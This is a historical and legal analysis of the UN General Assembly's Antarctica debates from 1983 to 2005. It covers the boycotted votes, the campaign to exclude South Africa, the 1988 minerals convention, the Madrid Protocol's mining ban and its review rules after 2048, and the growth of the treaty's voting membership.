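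The claimants objected that Antarctica was not ownerless. Seven countries had claimed parts of it, administered them and in some cases settled people there. Beauge, the Argentine delegate, called the comparison with the seabed and outer space a "legal aberration". Antarctica did differ from the moon, to which nobody had a comparable claim. But most governments did not recognize the Antarctic claims, and about 15 percent of the continent had no claimant. Whether or not the claimants were right, making Antarctica common heritage would have required their consent or a decision to override them.

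Chile, Argentina, Belgium and others also argued that the seabed and outer space had been legal vacuums when states wrote rules for them, whereas Antarctica already had a working regime. That was true of peace and science, but Harland himself told the committee that the purpose of the minerals negotiations was "to fill a gap in the Antarctic Treaty". The critics could therefore reasonably ask to help write the rules on minerals.

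Australia argued that the common heritage principle was designed for development, to organize the use of resources and share the proceeds. It said development had never been the main aim in Antarctica, where the environment was extremely vulnerable. The critics could answer that their own list included preservation, but their speeches partly support Australia's argument. Delegates who warned about the fragile ecosystem went on to list the copper, gold and oil that Antarctica might contain, and a country that expects a share of mining royalties has some reason to want mining. The consultative parties were badly placed to press this point while they were drafting rules for mining themselves. Both sides proposed to protect the continent and to exploit it, but they disagreed over who should be in charge.

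### Antigua and Barbuda's authority and Hayashi's reforms

Few critics described the institution they wanted. Antigua and Barbuda did, in a two-page outline that the United Nations printed with other governments' views in August 1984. Jacobs presented a version to the First Committee that November. He acknowledged that the consultative parties would never abandon the treaty and hand Antarctica to the UN, so his government proposed to keep the treaty and change who ran it.

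The existing parties would become permanent members of a new decision-making body. Other states would elect representatives of their regions to rotating seats, and no state or group of states would have a veto. A general assembly would meet once a year in New York. It would have a small secretariat, housed within the UN, that would work mainly on public information. The bans on military and nuclear activity would stay. The agreements on seals, marine life, and native plants and animals would become part of the treaty itself, and conservation groups would attend as observers. Work on the minerals regime would stop until the new body was ready.

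The body would also license the use of resources and pay the proceeds into a fund managed by the World Bank. The least developed countries would receive grants, poorer countries loans on easy terms, and richer ones loans on ordinary terms. In November Jacobs added that the money would come from taxes on fishing and eventually on mining, and that part of it would pay for looking after the Antarctic environment.

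The outline addressed several of the consultative parties' arguments. It kept these experienced states involved, and it accepted unequal tiers of membership, with a mixture of permanent and elected seats borrowed from the Security Council. But it did not give the number of seats, so nobody could tell whether the regions could outvote the permanent members. It reserved the permanent seats for the "Contracting Parties", a term that includes states without a vote, whereas Jacobs spoke in November of the consultative parties, of which there were half as many. The fund would also have had little income unless the fishing and mining that worried Jacobs went ahead.

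The plan's greatest difficulty was that it required amendments to the treaty, which every consultative party had to agree to. Claimants would have had to accept that a majority could overrule them on land they regarded as national territory. Woolcott told the same meeting that the consultative parties would not accept language that would eventually undermine the treaty or create "alternative or parallel mechanisms". Jacobs had placed his proposed authority under the treaty to avoid that charge. But Zegers ruled out any attempt to change the treaty without its parties' support. He also warned that Chile would refuse to take part in a substitute, and an authority without the countries that ran the stations would have had very little to govern.

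Hayashi ended his article with five suggestions that the consultative parties could have accepted more easily. He proposed that they regularly distribute their reports through the UN, consider a small secretariat, invite international organizations and countries outside the treaty to observe their meetings, and give more publicity to research useful to developing countries. He also suggested that somebody publish a periodical about Antarctica for general readers. He credited Malaysia with having drawn attention to the subject. His proposals addressed much of the complaint about secrecy, but none would have given a vote to a state that did not already have one.

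## Boycotted votes, South Africa and the end of the item, 1985–2005

The attempt to proceed by consensus lasted two years. On 2 December 1985, the First Committee met to act on four draft resolutions on Antarctica. Malaysia introduced one that asked for more study, Pakistan introduced one on minerals, and Burundi, for the African states, introduced one on South Africa. The fourth was a compromise reached in long talks between Malaysia and the consultative parties. Richard Woolcott, who still chaired the consultative parties' group in New York, withdrew it at the meeting.

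The UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 55th Meeting* (1985) shows how close the two sides had come. Woolcott said his group had found the compromise difficult but would have accepted it for the sake of consensus. Malaysia's Zain Azraai described the remaining differences as "quite small, but also, we must acknowledge, quite significant", though neither man explained what they were. Zain called the failure "only a detour", but the two sides took nine years to return to consensus.

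The other drafts suggest what caused the trouble. Malaysia's was fairly mild. As printed in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the First Committee*, it asked the Secretary-General to expand the 1984 study on three subjects: the information the consultative parties gave the UN, the role of UN agencies in the treaty system, and the significance of the Law of the Sea Convention in the Southern Ocean. The third subject was delicate. Zain told the committee that he meant the continental shelf and the ocean floor as well as the water, and a study of rights there could hardly avoid the territorial claims on land.

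Pakistan's draft went further, affirming that any use of Antarctic resources should keep the peace, protect the environment, rule out appropriation, and provide for international management and equitable sharing of the benefits. These were nearly the same as the five elements of common heritage that Malaysia had listed in 1983, though the draft did not use that term. A claimant state that supported the draft would have undermined its own claim.

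The committee adopted all three drafts, and the full Assembly adopted them on 16 December. Similar resolutions came before the Assembly every year. The table gives the main recorded votes in the full Assembly, beginning with the three the United Nations lists for 1985.

| Date | Resolution | What it asked | For | Against | Abstaining | Cast no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Dec 1985 | 40/156 A | An expanded UN study | 96 | 0 | 11 | 52 |
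| 16 Dec 1985 | 40/156 B | International management and shared benefits of resources; news of the minerals talks | 92 | 0 | 14 | 53 |
| 16 Dec 1985 | 40/156 C | Exclusion of South Africa from consultative meetings | 100 | 0 | 12 | 47 |
| 4 Dec 1986 | 41/88 A | Full information for the UN on all Antarctic matters | 94 | 0 | 12 | 53 |
| 30 Nov 1987 | 42/46 A | Exclusion of South Africa | 122 | 0 | 9 | 28 |
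| 30 Nov 1987 | 42/46 B | A halt to the minerals talks until all states could take part | 100 | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| 7 Dec 1988 | 43/83 A | A minerals regime negotiated by all states; a UN presence at treaty meetings | 100 | 0 | 6 | 53 |
| 7 Dec 1988 | 43/83 B | Exclusion of South Africa | 111 | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| 15 Dec 1989 | 44/124 A | Exclusion of South Africa | 114 | 0 | 7 | 38 |
| 12 Dec 1990 | 45/78 A | A larger UN role in Antarctic affairs | 98 | 0 | 7 | 54 |
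| 6 Dec 1991 | 46/41 A | A larger UN role in Antarctic affairs | 94 | 0 | 7 | 65 |

The last column is the rest of the UN's membership, which totalled 159 states until 1990 and 166 in 1991. It includes states that announced they were not participating, states that were absent, and South Africa, whose delegation the Assembly had barred. The first two groups can be told apart for one vote, on South Africa in 1987. Of the 28 states that cast no vote, 24 had formally declined to, according to *No consensus on Antarctica*.

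### Declining to vote

Only votes for and against count towards a majority in the Assembly, so staying out of a vote has the same effect on the result as abstaining or leaving the room, but it is recorded differently. Woolcott asked for roll-call votes in 1985 so that the minutes would show which states were not participating, and a footnote under each result lists them. In committee, 35 states stayed out of the votes on the study and on minerals.

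In January 1986 Tim Eggar, a junior foreign minister, told the UK Parliament that Britain and others had taken "the unusual step of registering disapproval" of the resolutions by not voting. NZPA-Reuter's *All should benefit from Ice—U.N* reported that observers took the gesture as "an expression of disdain". Voting no would also have registered disapproval, but it would have conceded that Antarctica was a proper subject for the Assembly to vote on. Had all 35 voted no on the study, it would still have passed in committee, by 80 to 35.

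Staying out of the votes also kept a mixed group of treaty members together. India and Argentina belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement and would have found it awkward to vote against resolutions that cited its declarations on Antarctica with approval. Italy spoke for six treaty members with no vote at consultative meetings, including Sweden and the Netherlands, and said they too would stay out, "exceptionally". These countries had the least say in the treaty system of any of its members, but they sided with those that ran it.

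The boycott mattered most because the resolutions depended on the states that ignored them to carry them out. The Press' *Vote declined* (1985) counted 18 consultative parties to the treaty and 14 others. None of the 18 voted in committee for the study or the minerals text. China abstained, South Africa could not vote, and the other 16 did not take part. The Secretary-General wrote a report without them, but the Assembly could not open a consultative meeting or suspend a negotiation, however large its majority. In November 1987 the Assembly called on the consultative parties to stop negotiating over minerals until every state could take part (UN General Assembly, 1987). Six months later they adopted a minerals convention, and the Assembly could only express its "deep regret".

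The consultative parties lost influence over the wording of the resolutions when they stopped voting. In 1983 they had helped write the terms of the first study. After the boycott began, the sponsors had much less reason to accommodate them, and the requests grew. In 1986 the UN General Assembly (1986) asked them to keep the Secretary-General fully informed so that the UN could act as the central repository for information on Antarctica. Another resolution that year, according to *The United Nations and Antarctica 1986* (1987), sought a moratorium on the minerals talks.

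The boycott also left the critics with results that looked unanimous. NZPA-Reuter's report of the 1985 minerals vote noted that there was "no dissenting vote", which was true but misleading, because the boycotting states had not voted. Canada, which had not yet joined the treaty, abstained on all three texts that year because it thought such votes divided the treaty's parties from everyone else. The boycott deepened that division and did not answer the complaint that Antarctica was run by a club.

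### Who broke ranks

Of the 32 treaty parties, 26 announced in committee that they would boycott the vote on the study. Nine governments outside the treaty joined them, including Greece, Israel and Honduras. But four treaty parties from the developing world, or close to it, broke with the boycott at least once.

India boycotted the votes on the study and on minerals, then voted to exclude apartheid South Africa. China, which had become a consultative party only that October, abstained on the study and minerals and voted for exclusion. Peru voted for the study, abstained on minerals and voted for exclusion. Romania, a communist state that counted itself among the developing countries, voted for all three. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay boycotted all three votes, including the one on South Africa.

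Woolcott had told the committee beforehand that one or two delegations wished to state a position on South Africa or to abstain, and that this did not affect their view of the treaty, so it would be too strong to call India's vote a rebellion. Peru's departure was more serious because it concerned the UN's role. Its delegate said every UN member had a natural interest in the continent's fate, and that an updated study would not interfere with the treaty. China said it wanted to avoid confrontation until the two sides agreed again. It supported the treaty but also hoped for "serious consideration" of reasonable proposals.

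These differences had narrowed by 1990. According to the United Nations voting list, China, India, Peru and Romania did not vote on that year's general resolution. Peru had become a consultative party the year before. Canada and Austria, which had abstained on the study in 1985 and had since joined the treaty, did not vote either. No treaty party voted for the resolution or abstained on it. Guatemala and Honduras, which had joined the boycott in committee in 1985 without belonging to the treaty, were among the 98 states that voted in favour. States that joined the treaty stopped voting with its critics, at least on questions about the UN's role.

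### South Africa

South Africa was one of the twelve signatories of 1959 and the only African party to the treaty. It had a vote even though most of the continent was trying to isolate it. African delegations had agreed in 1983 to drop an amendment about South Africa's participation, but in 1985 they brought their own resolution.

Burundi's delegate told the committee that the African Group did not wish to attack the treaty, only to see its members expel "the apartheid regime". The resolution urged the treaty's members to exclude South Africa from their meetings "at the earliest possible date" and to report to the Secretary-General on what they had done. Nigeria's delegate, Mgbokwere, made the fullest case for exclusion. The consultative parties said they acted in accordance with the UN Charter, but he could not see how they could do so while meeting with a government that denied most of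 its people their rights, occupied Namibia illegally and attacked its neighbours.

Not all African states voted for the African Group's text. In committee, Botswana, Lesotho and Ivory Coast declined to take part, and Malawi and Swaziland abstained. Four of these five were neighbours or near neighbours of South Africa and depended on it economically. In 1989 Lesotho submitted the African draft, according to UN General Assembly records, so the pressure on these four had evidently eased by then, or the cause had become harder to avoid.

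The Antarctic Treaty has no article on expelling or suspending a party, and South Africa could have blocked any amendment to add one. As an original signatory, it also had a permanent right to attend the parties' meetings. The general law of treaties allows the other parties to suspend a treaty with a member that has seriously breached it, but the African resolution did not accuse South Africa of breaking any Antarctic rule. It came closest in recalling that the treaty was meant to further the purposes of the UN Charter.

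Some members also had political reasons to dislike the precedent. If the group had excluded South Africa for its conduct at home, it would have been asked about other governments. Chile was also a consultative party, and three days before the Assembly voted on South Africa, it had adopted a resolution on human rights in Chile by 88 votes to 11, with 47 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

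The consultative parties could have made these arguments at the decisive meeting, but did not. Woolcott mentioned the South African draft only to explain how his group would vote. The clearest objection came from Turkey, then outside the treaty, whose delegate said that "whatever our abhorrence" of the regime, the UN should not advise the parties on their membership. By staying silent, the other consultative parties avoided defending South Africa in public, but they also left Mgbokwere's argument unanswered. His was the one demand in these years that had little to do with which states could afford an Antarctic station.

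The demand to exclude South Africa drew wider support than any other. On 30 November 1987, 122 governments voted for exclusion in the UN General Assembly, while 100 voted for the minerals text the same day. At least 21 governments voted on South Africa but not on minerals. Beck (1988), in *Another sterile annual ritual?*, saw growing signs of strain inside the treaty system over the issue, but the system never split. The Assembly repeated its appeal in 1988, 1989 and 1990, and the demand continued afterwards, but South Africa kept its place.

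The dispute ended because South Africa dismantled apartheid. That process was under way by late 1993, and the African states stopped asking for the country's exclusion. Beck (1994), in *The United Nations and Antarctica 1993*, called this "one significant advance" in an otherwise familiar debate. The treaty parties still refused to vote that year, and by then they also refused to join the discussion. In 1994 South Africa elected its first democratic government and regained its seat in the Assembly. The new government inherited the place at the consultative meetings that the old one had acquired in 1959, and the treaty's members never had to find out whether they could remove one of their own.

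### Back to consensus and off the agenda

On 15 December 1994 the General Assembly adopted resolution 49/80, its first on Antarctica to pass without a vote since 1984. South Africa was no longer in dispute, and the consultative parties had agreed in 1991 to ban mining, which removed the other main cause of the breakdown in consensus. In *Twenty years on*, Beck (2004) attributes the new consensus to a broader appreciation of the treaty system's merits, but adds that the divisions never completely disappeared.

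The debates also became rarer. After debating the item for twelve consecutive years, the Assembly skipped 1995, returned to it in 1996 and then debated it every three years. The 1999 resolution largely repeated the wording of 1996 (Beck, 2000, *The UN and Antarctica, 1999*). Its main practical effect was to ask the Secretary-General for another report to guide the next discussion. In May 1999 the treaty parties had declared at Lima that they were working more with bodies such as the UN Environment Programme, but that the treaty system remained the way forward.

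Malaysia, which had put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda, also proposed the amendments that removed it. The First Committee accepted these in November 2005, agreeing that the Assembly would not return to Antarctica in 2008 and that the Secretary-General would write no more reports. The Assembly adopted the text in December as resolution 60/47, again without a vote. It remained "seized" of the question, meaning that the matter was still formally before it, but set no date for another debate. In *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005*, Beck (2006) asked whether this was the end and whether Malaysia might join the treaty, which it did in 2011.

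### What the debates changed

Peter Beck followed the item for the journal *Polar Record* from its first years. His *Antarctica and the United Nations* (Beck, 2017) describes the UN as having had "a virtual non-role" in managing the continent. He concludes that the main result of the debates was "merely to reaffirm the merits and central role" of the treaty system.

The recorded votes mostly support his view. The Assembly asked for a halt to the minerals talks, but they continued until a text was signed. It asked year after year for South Africa's exclusion and did not get it. It never came close to achieving international management of resources. The consultative parties still decide by consensus among themselves, and the critics had lost most of their energy by the time Malaysia let the item lapse. As early as 1987, Beck had noticed that critics were beginning to see the need to work for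 change from inside the treaty.

Others credit the debates with forcing the treaty system to open up. Pakistan's delegate, Saeed, told the committee in 1985 that ordinary treaty members had gained access to the minerals talks "as an outcome of the General Assembly's discussions". He was not a neutral judge, and in the same speech he complained that these members took part on unequal terms and that states outside the treaty were excluded. But the timing supports his claim, since the consultative parties first admitted ordinary members as observers in 1983, just as Malaysia's item reached the agenda.

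That opening, and the access to the minerals talks that followed, came while the two sides were still writing resolutions together. From 1985 the critics won larger majorities and made bolder demands, but it is hard to name a concession made in response to a particular resolution. The mining ban is the one major change from the boycott years that might owe something to outside pressure. Otherwise, the critics seem to have gained more from a modest text that the consultative parties had helped to draft than from a hundred votes that those parties refused to recognize.

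Beck's own account also allows for more influence than the word "merely" suggests. He thinks the item is unlikely to return as long as UN members believe that the treaty powers are meeting "the conditions implicit in UN debates and resolutions". If so, the Assembly accepted the treaty system on conditions that the consultative parties have had to keep meeting. But the regular debates and reports that might have shown whether they were doing so ended in 2005. A government that thought they had failed would now have to start as Malaysia did in 1983, by writing to the Secretary-General and seeking votes.

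## The minerals convention, the mining ban and outside pressure

The 1991 mining ban is the best evidence that outside pressure changed anything in the boycott years. In 1988 the consultative parties had adopted a convention that would have allowed mining, and most of the world had no part in writing it. The convention was the hardest test of their claim to act for mankind, because mining rules would do more than restrain the parties themselves.

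The parties negotiated a minerals convention even though nobody had found a deposit worth mining. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 American report, gives two reasons. Companies had shown interest in prospecting as early as 1969, and prospecting without agreed rules could have destabilized the treaty. The parties also expected to agree more easily before anyone made a large discovery. These were good reasons to have rules, but not to let only treaty members write them.

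### How a mine would have opened

Yoshida's *Adoption of the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* reports that 20 consultative parties and 13 other treaty members adopted the convention in Wellington on 2 June 1988. More than 120 UN members were absent. The Heritage Foundation quotes Chris Beeby, the New Zealand diplomat who led the drafting, as saying the convention's basic principle was that any potentially profitable mining activity would be "prohibited unless specifically authorized".

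Under the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), prospecting did not require permission. A government had only to give nine months' notice before its company surveyed an area or drilled up to 25 metres deep. The company gained no right to what it found, and it needed permission for each stage beyond prospecting.

Any party could ask for an area to be opened for a particular mineral. A scientific committee would then assess the likely damage, and a special meeting would discuss whether the request met the convention's standards. Both bodies were open to every party but could only advise. A new Antarctic Mineral Resources Commission would decide by consensus, so any one of its members could keep an area closed.

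States that were consultative parties when the convention opened for signature in November 1988 would have permanent seats on the Commission once they joined. Others could have seats only while they did substantial research relevant to mining decisions, or while they sponsored exploration or mining. If a newcomer had no vote under the Antarctic Treaty, a single member's objection could keep it out. In 1984 Malaysia had asked why a research test should decide who made the rules for minerals. The parties kept the test and added sponsorship of exploration or mining as a second way to qualify.

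Once the Commission had opened an area, a regulatory committee of ten would take over. Claimant states would have four seats, including one for whichever country claimed the area. The other six would go to states without claims, including the United States and the Soviet Union. At least three of the ten members would have to be developing countries.

The committee could approve the terms of a mine only by a two-thirds majority that included a majority of the four claimants and a majority of the other six members. If everyone voted, two claimants or three of the other members could block a mine. The country that claimed the area would also nominate the remaining claimants on the committee. In the sector it claimed, Australia could therefore have picked the other three claimants and needed only one of them to vote with it to block a mine. The claimants thus gained a large say over mining without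 other countries having to recognise their claims.

The convention offered developing countries that joined help to take part. Its Commission was to set out opportunities for joint ventures, and when companies competed for the same block, the bid with the broadest participation would have priority. Any surplus income would support Antarctic research, with special encouragement for scientists from developing countries. But the convention did not provide for general profit-sharing like that planned for the deep seabed, and only members of the Antarctic Treaty could join it. States outside the treaty had to rely on a promise that the parties would consider the interests of "the international community as a whole".

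### Malaysia's response

Six days after the Wellington meeting, Malaysia and 18 other states protested in a letter circulated by the United Nations. They said the consultative parties had acted in "complete disregard" of the Assembly's request to suspend the talks.

Malaysia's delegate, Ismail, gave a fuller response in the First Committee on 21 November 1988. According to the UN General Assembly's *Compte rendu sténographique de la 44e séance* (1988), he accused the parties of hurrying to present the world with a fait accompli. He asked why they had rushed if, as they kept saying, mining was a distant prospect, the technology was not ready and prices were too low.

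The American report gives an innocent explanation, that agreement was easier before a discovery. But it also partly supports Ismail's suspicion, because it lists the UN's growing interest among the factors that spurred the parties to finish. The Assembly had asked them to stop, but its attention seems to have sped them up. The report also notes that any of the parties could call for a review of the treaty in 1991, and that having a regime in place before then would show they could handle new problems.

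Ismail said that the convention was not an environmental agreement and read like a code of conduct for miners. He cited the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which represented more than 200 environmental groups in 35 countries and considered the convention fundamentally flawed. His description was harsh, because any Commission member could keep an area closed and no mining could begin until the parties had judged that it would do no significant harm.

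He was more accurate about membership. He argued that in practice only consultative parties could be full members of the Commission, while everyone else would be observers. This was nearly right, because a state that sponsored a mine could have joined without consultative status only if no existing member objected.

Ismail repeated Malaysia's view that any mining should come under international management, with a fair division of the benefits, but he did not ask for a ban. Lewis, the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda, called mining a grave threat to the environment but also claimed that his country had a right to share in the safe exploitation of Antarctic resources. At the end of 1988 the leading critics still wanted a different mining regime.

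### Australia and France withdraw their support

The convention needed ratification by 16 consultative parties, including every state required to set up the regulatory committees for all parts of the continent. In effect, all seven claimants and both superpowers had to ratify. The rule protected the claimants, but it also let any one of them block the agreement.

On 22 May 1989, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign the minerals convention and would seek a mining ban within the treaty system. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* says that Hawke went against his officials' advice, under pressure from abroad and at home, including from John Howard, the leader of the opposition. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the initiative in August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the two men said that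 mining was incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment.

Other governments did not abandon the convention at once. The list of signatories in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* has 19 names, including Chile and New Zealand, and China, Czechoslovakia and Japan signed after Hawke's announcement. But no state ratified the convention. The Philippine delegate told the First Committee that by November Chile, India and New Zealand supported Australia's plan for a comprehensive environmental agreement (UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 44th Meeting* (1989)).

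The consultative parties began negotiating a replacement at Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990 and continued in Madrid. In June 1991 the British minister Tristan Garel-Jones told Parliament that most of them accepted the draft, but that the United States wanted more time to consider how a mining ban could be amended (Hansard (1991)). The parties adopted the final text on 4 October. Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol, is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The protocol took effect on 14 January 1998.

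### What can change after 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, though many people believe that it expires in 2048. The treaty parties have tried to correct the mistake at least twice. They noted the "widespread misconception" in 2016, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* reports, and warned of it again in a declaration at Helsinki in 2023, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*.

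The consultative parties can amend the protocol at any time if they are unanimous. From 14 January 2048, any one of them will also be able to seek amendments by calling a review conference.

| | By unanimity, at any time | Through a review conference, after 14 January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a change | All consultative parties | A majority of the protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991 |
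| To bring it into force | Ratification by all consultative parties | Ratification by three-quarters of the consultative parties, including all those of 1991 |
| To lift the mining ban | A binding mining regime must be in force | The amendment must include a binding mining regime |

There were 26 consultative parties in 1991, and there are 29 now. Because all 26 must ratify an amendment, and 26 is more than three-quarters of 29, the three-quarters rule for ratification currently adds nothing. Under the new route, each of the 26 will still be able to stop an amendment from taking effect, but the three states that have gained a vote since 1991, Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, will lose that power.

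The Australian Antarctic Program describes the first vote as a vote of the consultative parties, but the protocol refers to "the Parties", which covers every state that has joined it. Countries that cannot vote at ordinary meetings would therefore have a vote at the conference, although they could not adopt anything without the support of 20 of the 26.

The ban is most vulnerable to an exit clause that the Australian summary leaves out. If a conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban and it has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. A government that wants to mine after 2048 would first need a majority that includes 20 of the original 26 to adopt the amendment, and it could not leave by this route before 2053. One country could still veto the amendment after that vote, but the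 ban would then hold only for the states that chose to stay.

Daily Maverick (2024) reasonably warns that the mining ban, though it has no expiry date, is "not immune to expiry", and says this is what the United States wanted in 1991. The exit clause was probably a response to the American objection that June.

### What brought about the ban

Malaysia followed Australia on the ban itself. Its ambassador, Razali, called for a mining ban in the First Committee in November 1989, six months after Hawke's announcement, and quoted both Hawke and Rocard in support. He proposed making the continent a nature reserve or world park.

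Environmental groups had opposed mining for much longer and were gaining allies before Australia acted. Razali told the UN General Assembly committee that the European Parliament had rejected Antarctic mining in September 1987 and called for a strict ban in February 1989. He also cited a petition against mining sent to 121 New Zealand scientists who had worked on Antarctic programmes. Of the 89 who replied, 81 supported it. Razali chose figures that helped his case, but even if everyone who did not reply disagreed with the petition, two-thirds of the scientists asked opposed mining.

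Oil spills probably influenced the timing most. In late January 1989 the *Bahia Paraiso*, an Argentine supply ship carrying about 250,000 gallons of fuel, was wrecked near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula. On 24 March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Alaskan clean-up took place in spring, within reach of towns, and used 1,400 boats and 11,300 people at its peak, but the state government still had to finish the work. No such force was available in Antarctica. Hawke made his announcement eight weeks after the Alaskan spill.

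Domestic politics helps to explain why Australia moved first. The opposition was also against mining, so Hawke would have struggled to defend signing the convention to voters who had just watched the Alaskan disaster. In France, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau led a popular campaign against the convention. Both countries also held claims, so their refusal counted for far more than one from a country such as Belgium or Italy, which also opposed mining.

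Governments gave up little by banning mining, because commercial interest was weak. In 1986 the Heritage Foundation quoted the geologist James Zumberge, who said that nobody knew of an Antarctic deposit likely to have economic value in the foreseeable future. The lack of known valuable deposits explains why so few governments fought to keep the convention, but not why they changed their minds, since it was just as true in June 1988, when the same governments adopted rules for mining.

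The UN campaign probably had a small and indirect influence. The annual debates gave environmental groups another audience and made it more embarrassing for the consultative parties to plan mining in the name of mankind. The Philippine delegate, Reyes, thought in 1989 that the parties were beginning to take account of concerns raised at the UN. The Australian government's account of Hawke's decision gives environmental reasons and does not mention the Assembly, but Australia was boycotting the Assembly's votes on Antarctica and had little reason to credit it. The parties had also ignored the Assembly's requests to suspend the minerals talks, which is stronger evidence against a large role.

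### The vote stays where it was

Neither the protocol nor the prohibition on mining appeased the critics at first, according to *The 1991 UN session*, an article in *Polar Record*. Razali had explained why two years earlier. Though he praised the governments that opposed mining, he asked whether 25 countries could "arrogate to themselves the exclusive right" to decide for Antarctica when 134 UN members had no say.

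He had also argued that the voting rule harmed the environment. States that wanted a vote built stations to prove their interest, and the number of stations had risen from 34 in 1983 to 57 in 1989. Many stood on the 2 percent of the continent free of ice, where they competed for space with breeding wildlife. Some governments would have built them anyway, but the research test for a vote rewarded activity that the treaty parties were supposed to limit.

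The ban did answer the complaint about wealth. Malaysia had asked what right the consultative parties had to divide the income from Antarctic minerals, and now there would be no income for anyone, including governments that had hoped for royalties. Britain's claim that the parties' rules restricted only themselves became much more convincing, since outsiders gave up nothing that members could still take. Governments that wanted the continent protected had arguably done better than they would have under a UN mining authority, which would have had revenue to raise.

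The critics gained very little on the question of who decides. Every party to the protocol may sit on its Committee for Environmental Protection, but the committee only advises the consultative meetings. States outside the treaty have no seat on the committee, and they would have no vote at a review conference unless they first joined both the treaty and the protocol. If the parties ever lift the mining ban, they must agree on a mining regime that protects the claimants' interests. They have not committed to sharing the proceeds with the rest of the world.

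## How outsiders were admitted, from India to the latest applicants

The consultative parties kept the rule that only active states may vote, but they accepted more states as active. When Mahathir raised Antarctica at the UN in 1982, the original twelve had given a vote to only two others, Poland and West Germany. Over the next eight years, thirteen more states gained a vote. India and Brazil were the first, eleven weeks before the debate Malaysia had requested.

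### India changes sides

In June 1981 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, telephoned her environment secretary, S. Z. Qasim, and asked whether India could reach Antarctica. Qasim had only an academic knowledge of the continent, but he said yes, and he led a 21-member expedition that left Goa on 6 December. India Environment Portal's *One hot day in June* (2003) says the government kept the project secret, partly to avoid criticism if it failed. The team set up an uncrewed weather station, and a second expedition followed the next year.

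During the law of the sea negotiations, India had tried and failed to have Antarctica treated as common heritage. Its government was interested in the continent's minerals and had concluded that it could influence the treaty states only by joining them. India's first expedition sailed almost ten months before Mahathir's speech, so Malaysia's campaign cannot have prompted it. But the campaign probably explains why the consultative parties admitted India so quickly.

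The list kept by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty shows that India joined the treaty on 19 August 1983, the same day the consultative parties adopted their common position on Malaysia's request. India gained a vote 24 days later, on 12 September. Every other state that gained a vote after joining waited at least two years, and Brazil, which gained its vote on the same day as India, had waited more than eight years.

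Sources disagree about when Brazil became a voting member. Universal Compendium, an unofficial list, gives 27 September, the last day of that year's consultative meeting in Canberra. The secretariat is the better authority, and its date is the day before the meeting opened, which would have let India and Brazil attend as voting members.

India got the vote before it had the permanent station that the parties normally expected, and built its first during its third expedition. An archive listing at the University of Tasmania describes an Indian note stating that India "considered itself entitled" to consultative status. The parties could have asked for a longer record first, but the UN was about to take up Malaysia's request, so they had good reason not to keep India waiting.

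The vote gave India a full place in the minerals talks, which ordinary treaty members could not yet attend, and the power to block any decision. In return, the consultative parties gained an influential ally at the UN, where India helped resist Malaysia's proposed committee in 1984 and joined most of the boycott a year later.

When India hosted the 2024 consultative meeting in Kochi, it still urged the other parties not to run the treaty as an "exclusive club", according to *46th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM-46)*, a PWOnlyIAS summary for Indian examination candidates. But by then it was asking them to admit more members, and no longer asking them to answer to the General Assembly.

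### Who gained a vote, and when

The table uses the secretariat's dates and adds East Germany, which had a vote from 1987 until German unification in October 1990.

| Date | Developing countries | Other countries | Total with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1959 (in force June 1961) | Argentina, Chile | Australia, Belgium, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, Soviet Union (now Russia), United Kingdom, United States | 12 |
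| July 1977 | | Poland | 13 |
| March 1981 | | West Germany | 14 |
| Sept 1983 | Brazil, India | | 16 |
| Oct 1985 | China, Uruguay | | 18 |
| Oct 1987 | | East Germany, Italy | 20 |
| Sept 1988 | | Spain, Sweden | 22 |
| Oct 1989 | Peru | Finland, South Korea | 25 |
| Nov 1990 | Ecuador | Netherlands | 26, without East Germany |
| June 1998 | | Bulgaria | 27 |
| June 2004 | | Ukraine | 28 |
| April 2014 | | Czech Republic | 29 |
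| Dec 2026 | | | 29 |

South Korea was industrializing fast in 1989 and could be counted as either developing or developed. Either way, the first four states to gain a vote after Mahathir's speech were all developing countries. No developing country has gained a vote since Ecuador in 1990, and the three states that have gained one since then are all European.

The growth of the 1980s coincided with the UN debates and also with the minerals negotiations, which gave governments a separate reason to want a vote. Spain and Sweden gained theirs two months before the minerals convention opened for signature, in time to qualify for permanent seats on its commission. A government could have wanted a vote early for that reason, even if it had no interest in the UN dispute.

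The newcomers made the group more representative. The 29 consultative parties have 55 percent of the world's population, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*, and China and India account for well over half of that. But South Africa is still the only African party to the treaty, voting or non-voting.

### Observers, papers and a secretariat

The consultative parties made other changes that the critics had asked for, though some came so late that the UN debates can hardly have caused them.

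The evidence that critics influenced the treaty system is strongest for the decision to let non-consultative parties observe the Canberra meeting in 1983. The decision came within a year of Mahathir's speech. That October, The Christian Science Monitor reported that American officials were eager to show that the treaty system could cope with new political and commercial pressures. One American diplomat told the newspaper that the "club" had to work more openly and relax its rules. Even the Heritage Foundation gave the critics much of the credit.

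Pressure also came from inside the treaty, where twelve parties had no vote by September 1983 and some of them objected. The consultative parties might soon have had to admit the non-voting parties as observers even without the UN debate, but the debate at least made it harder to delay.

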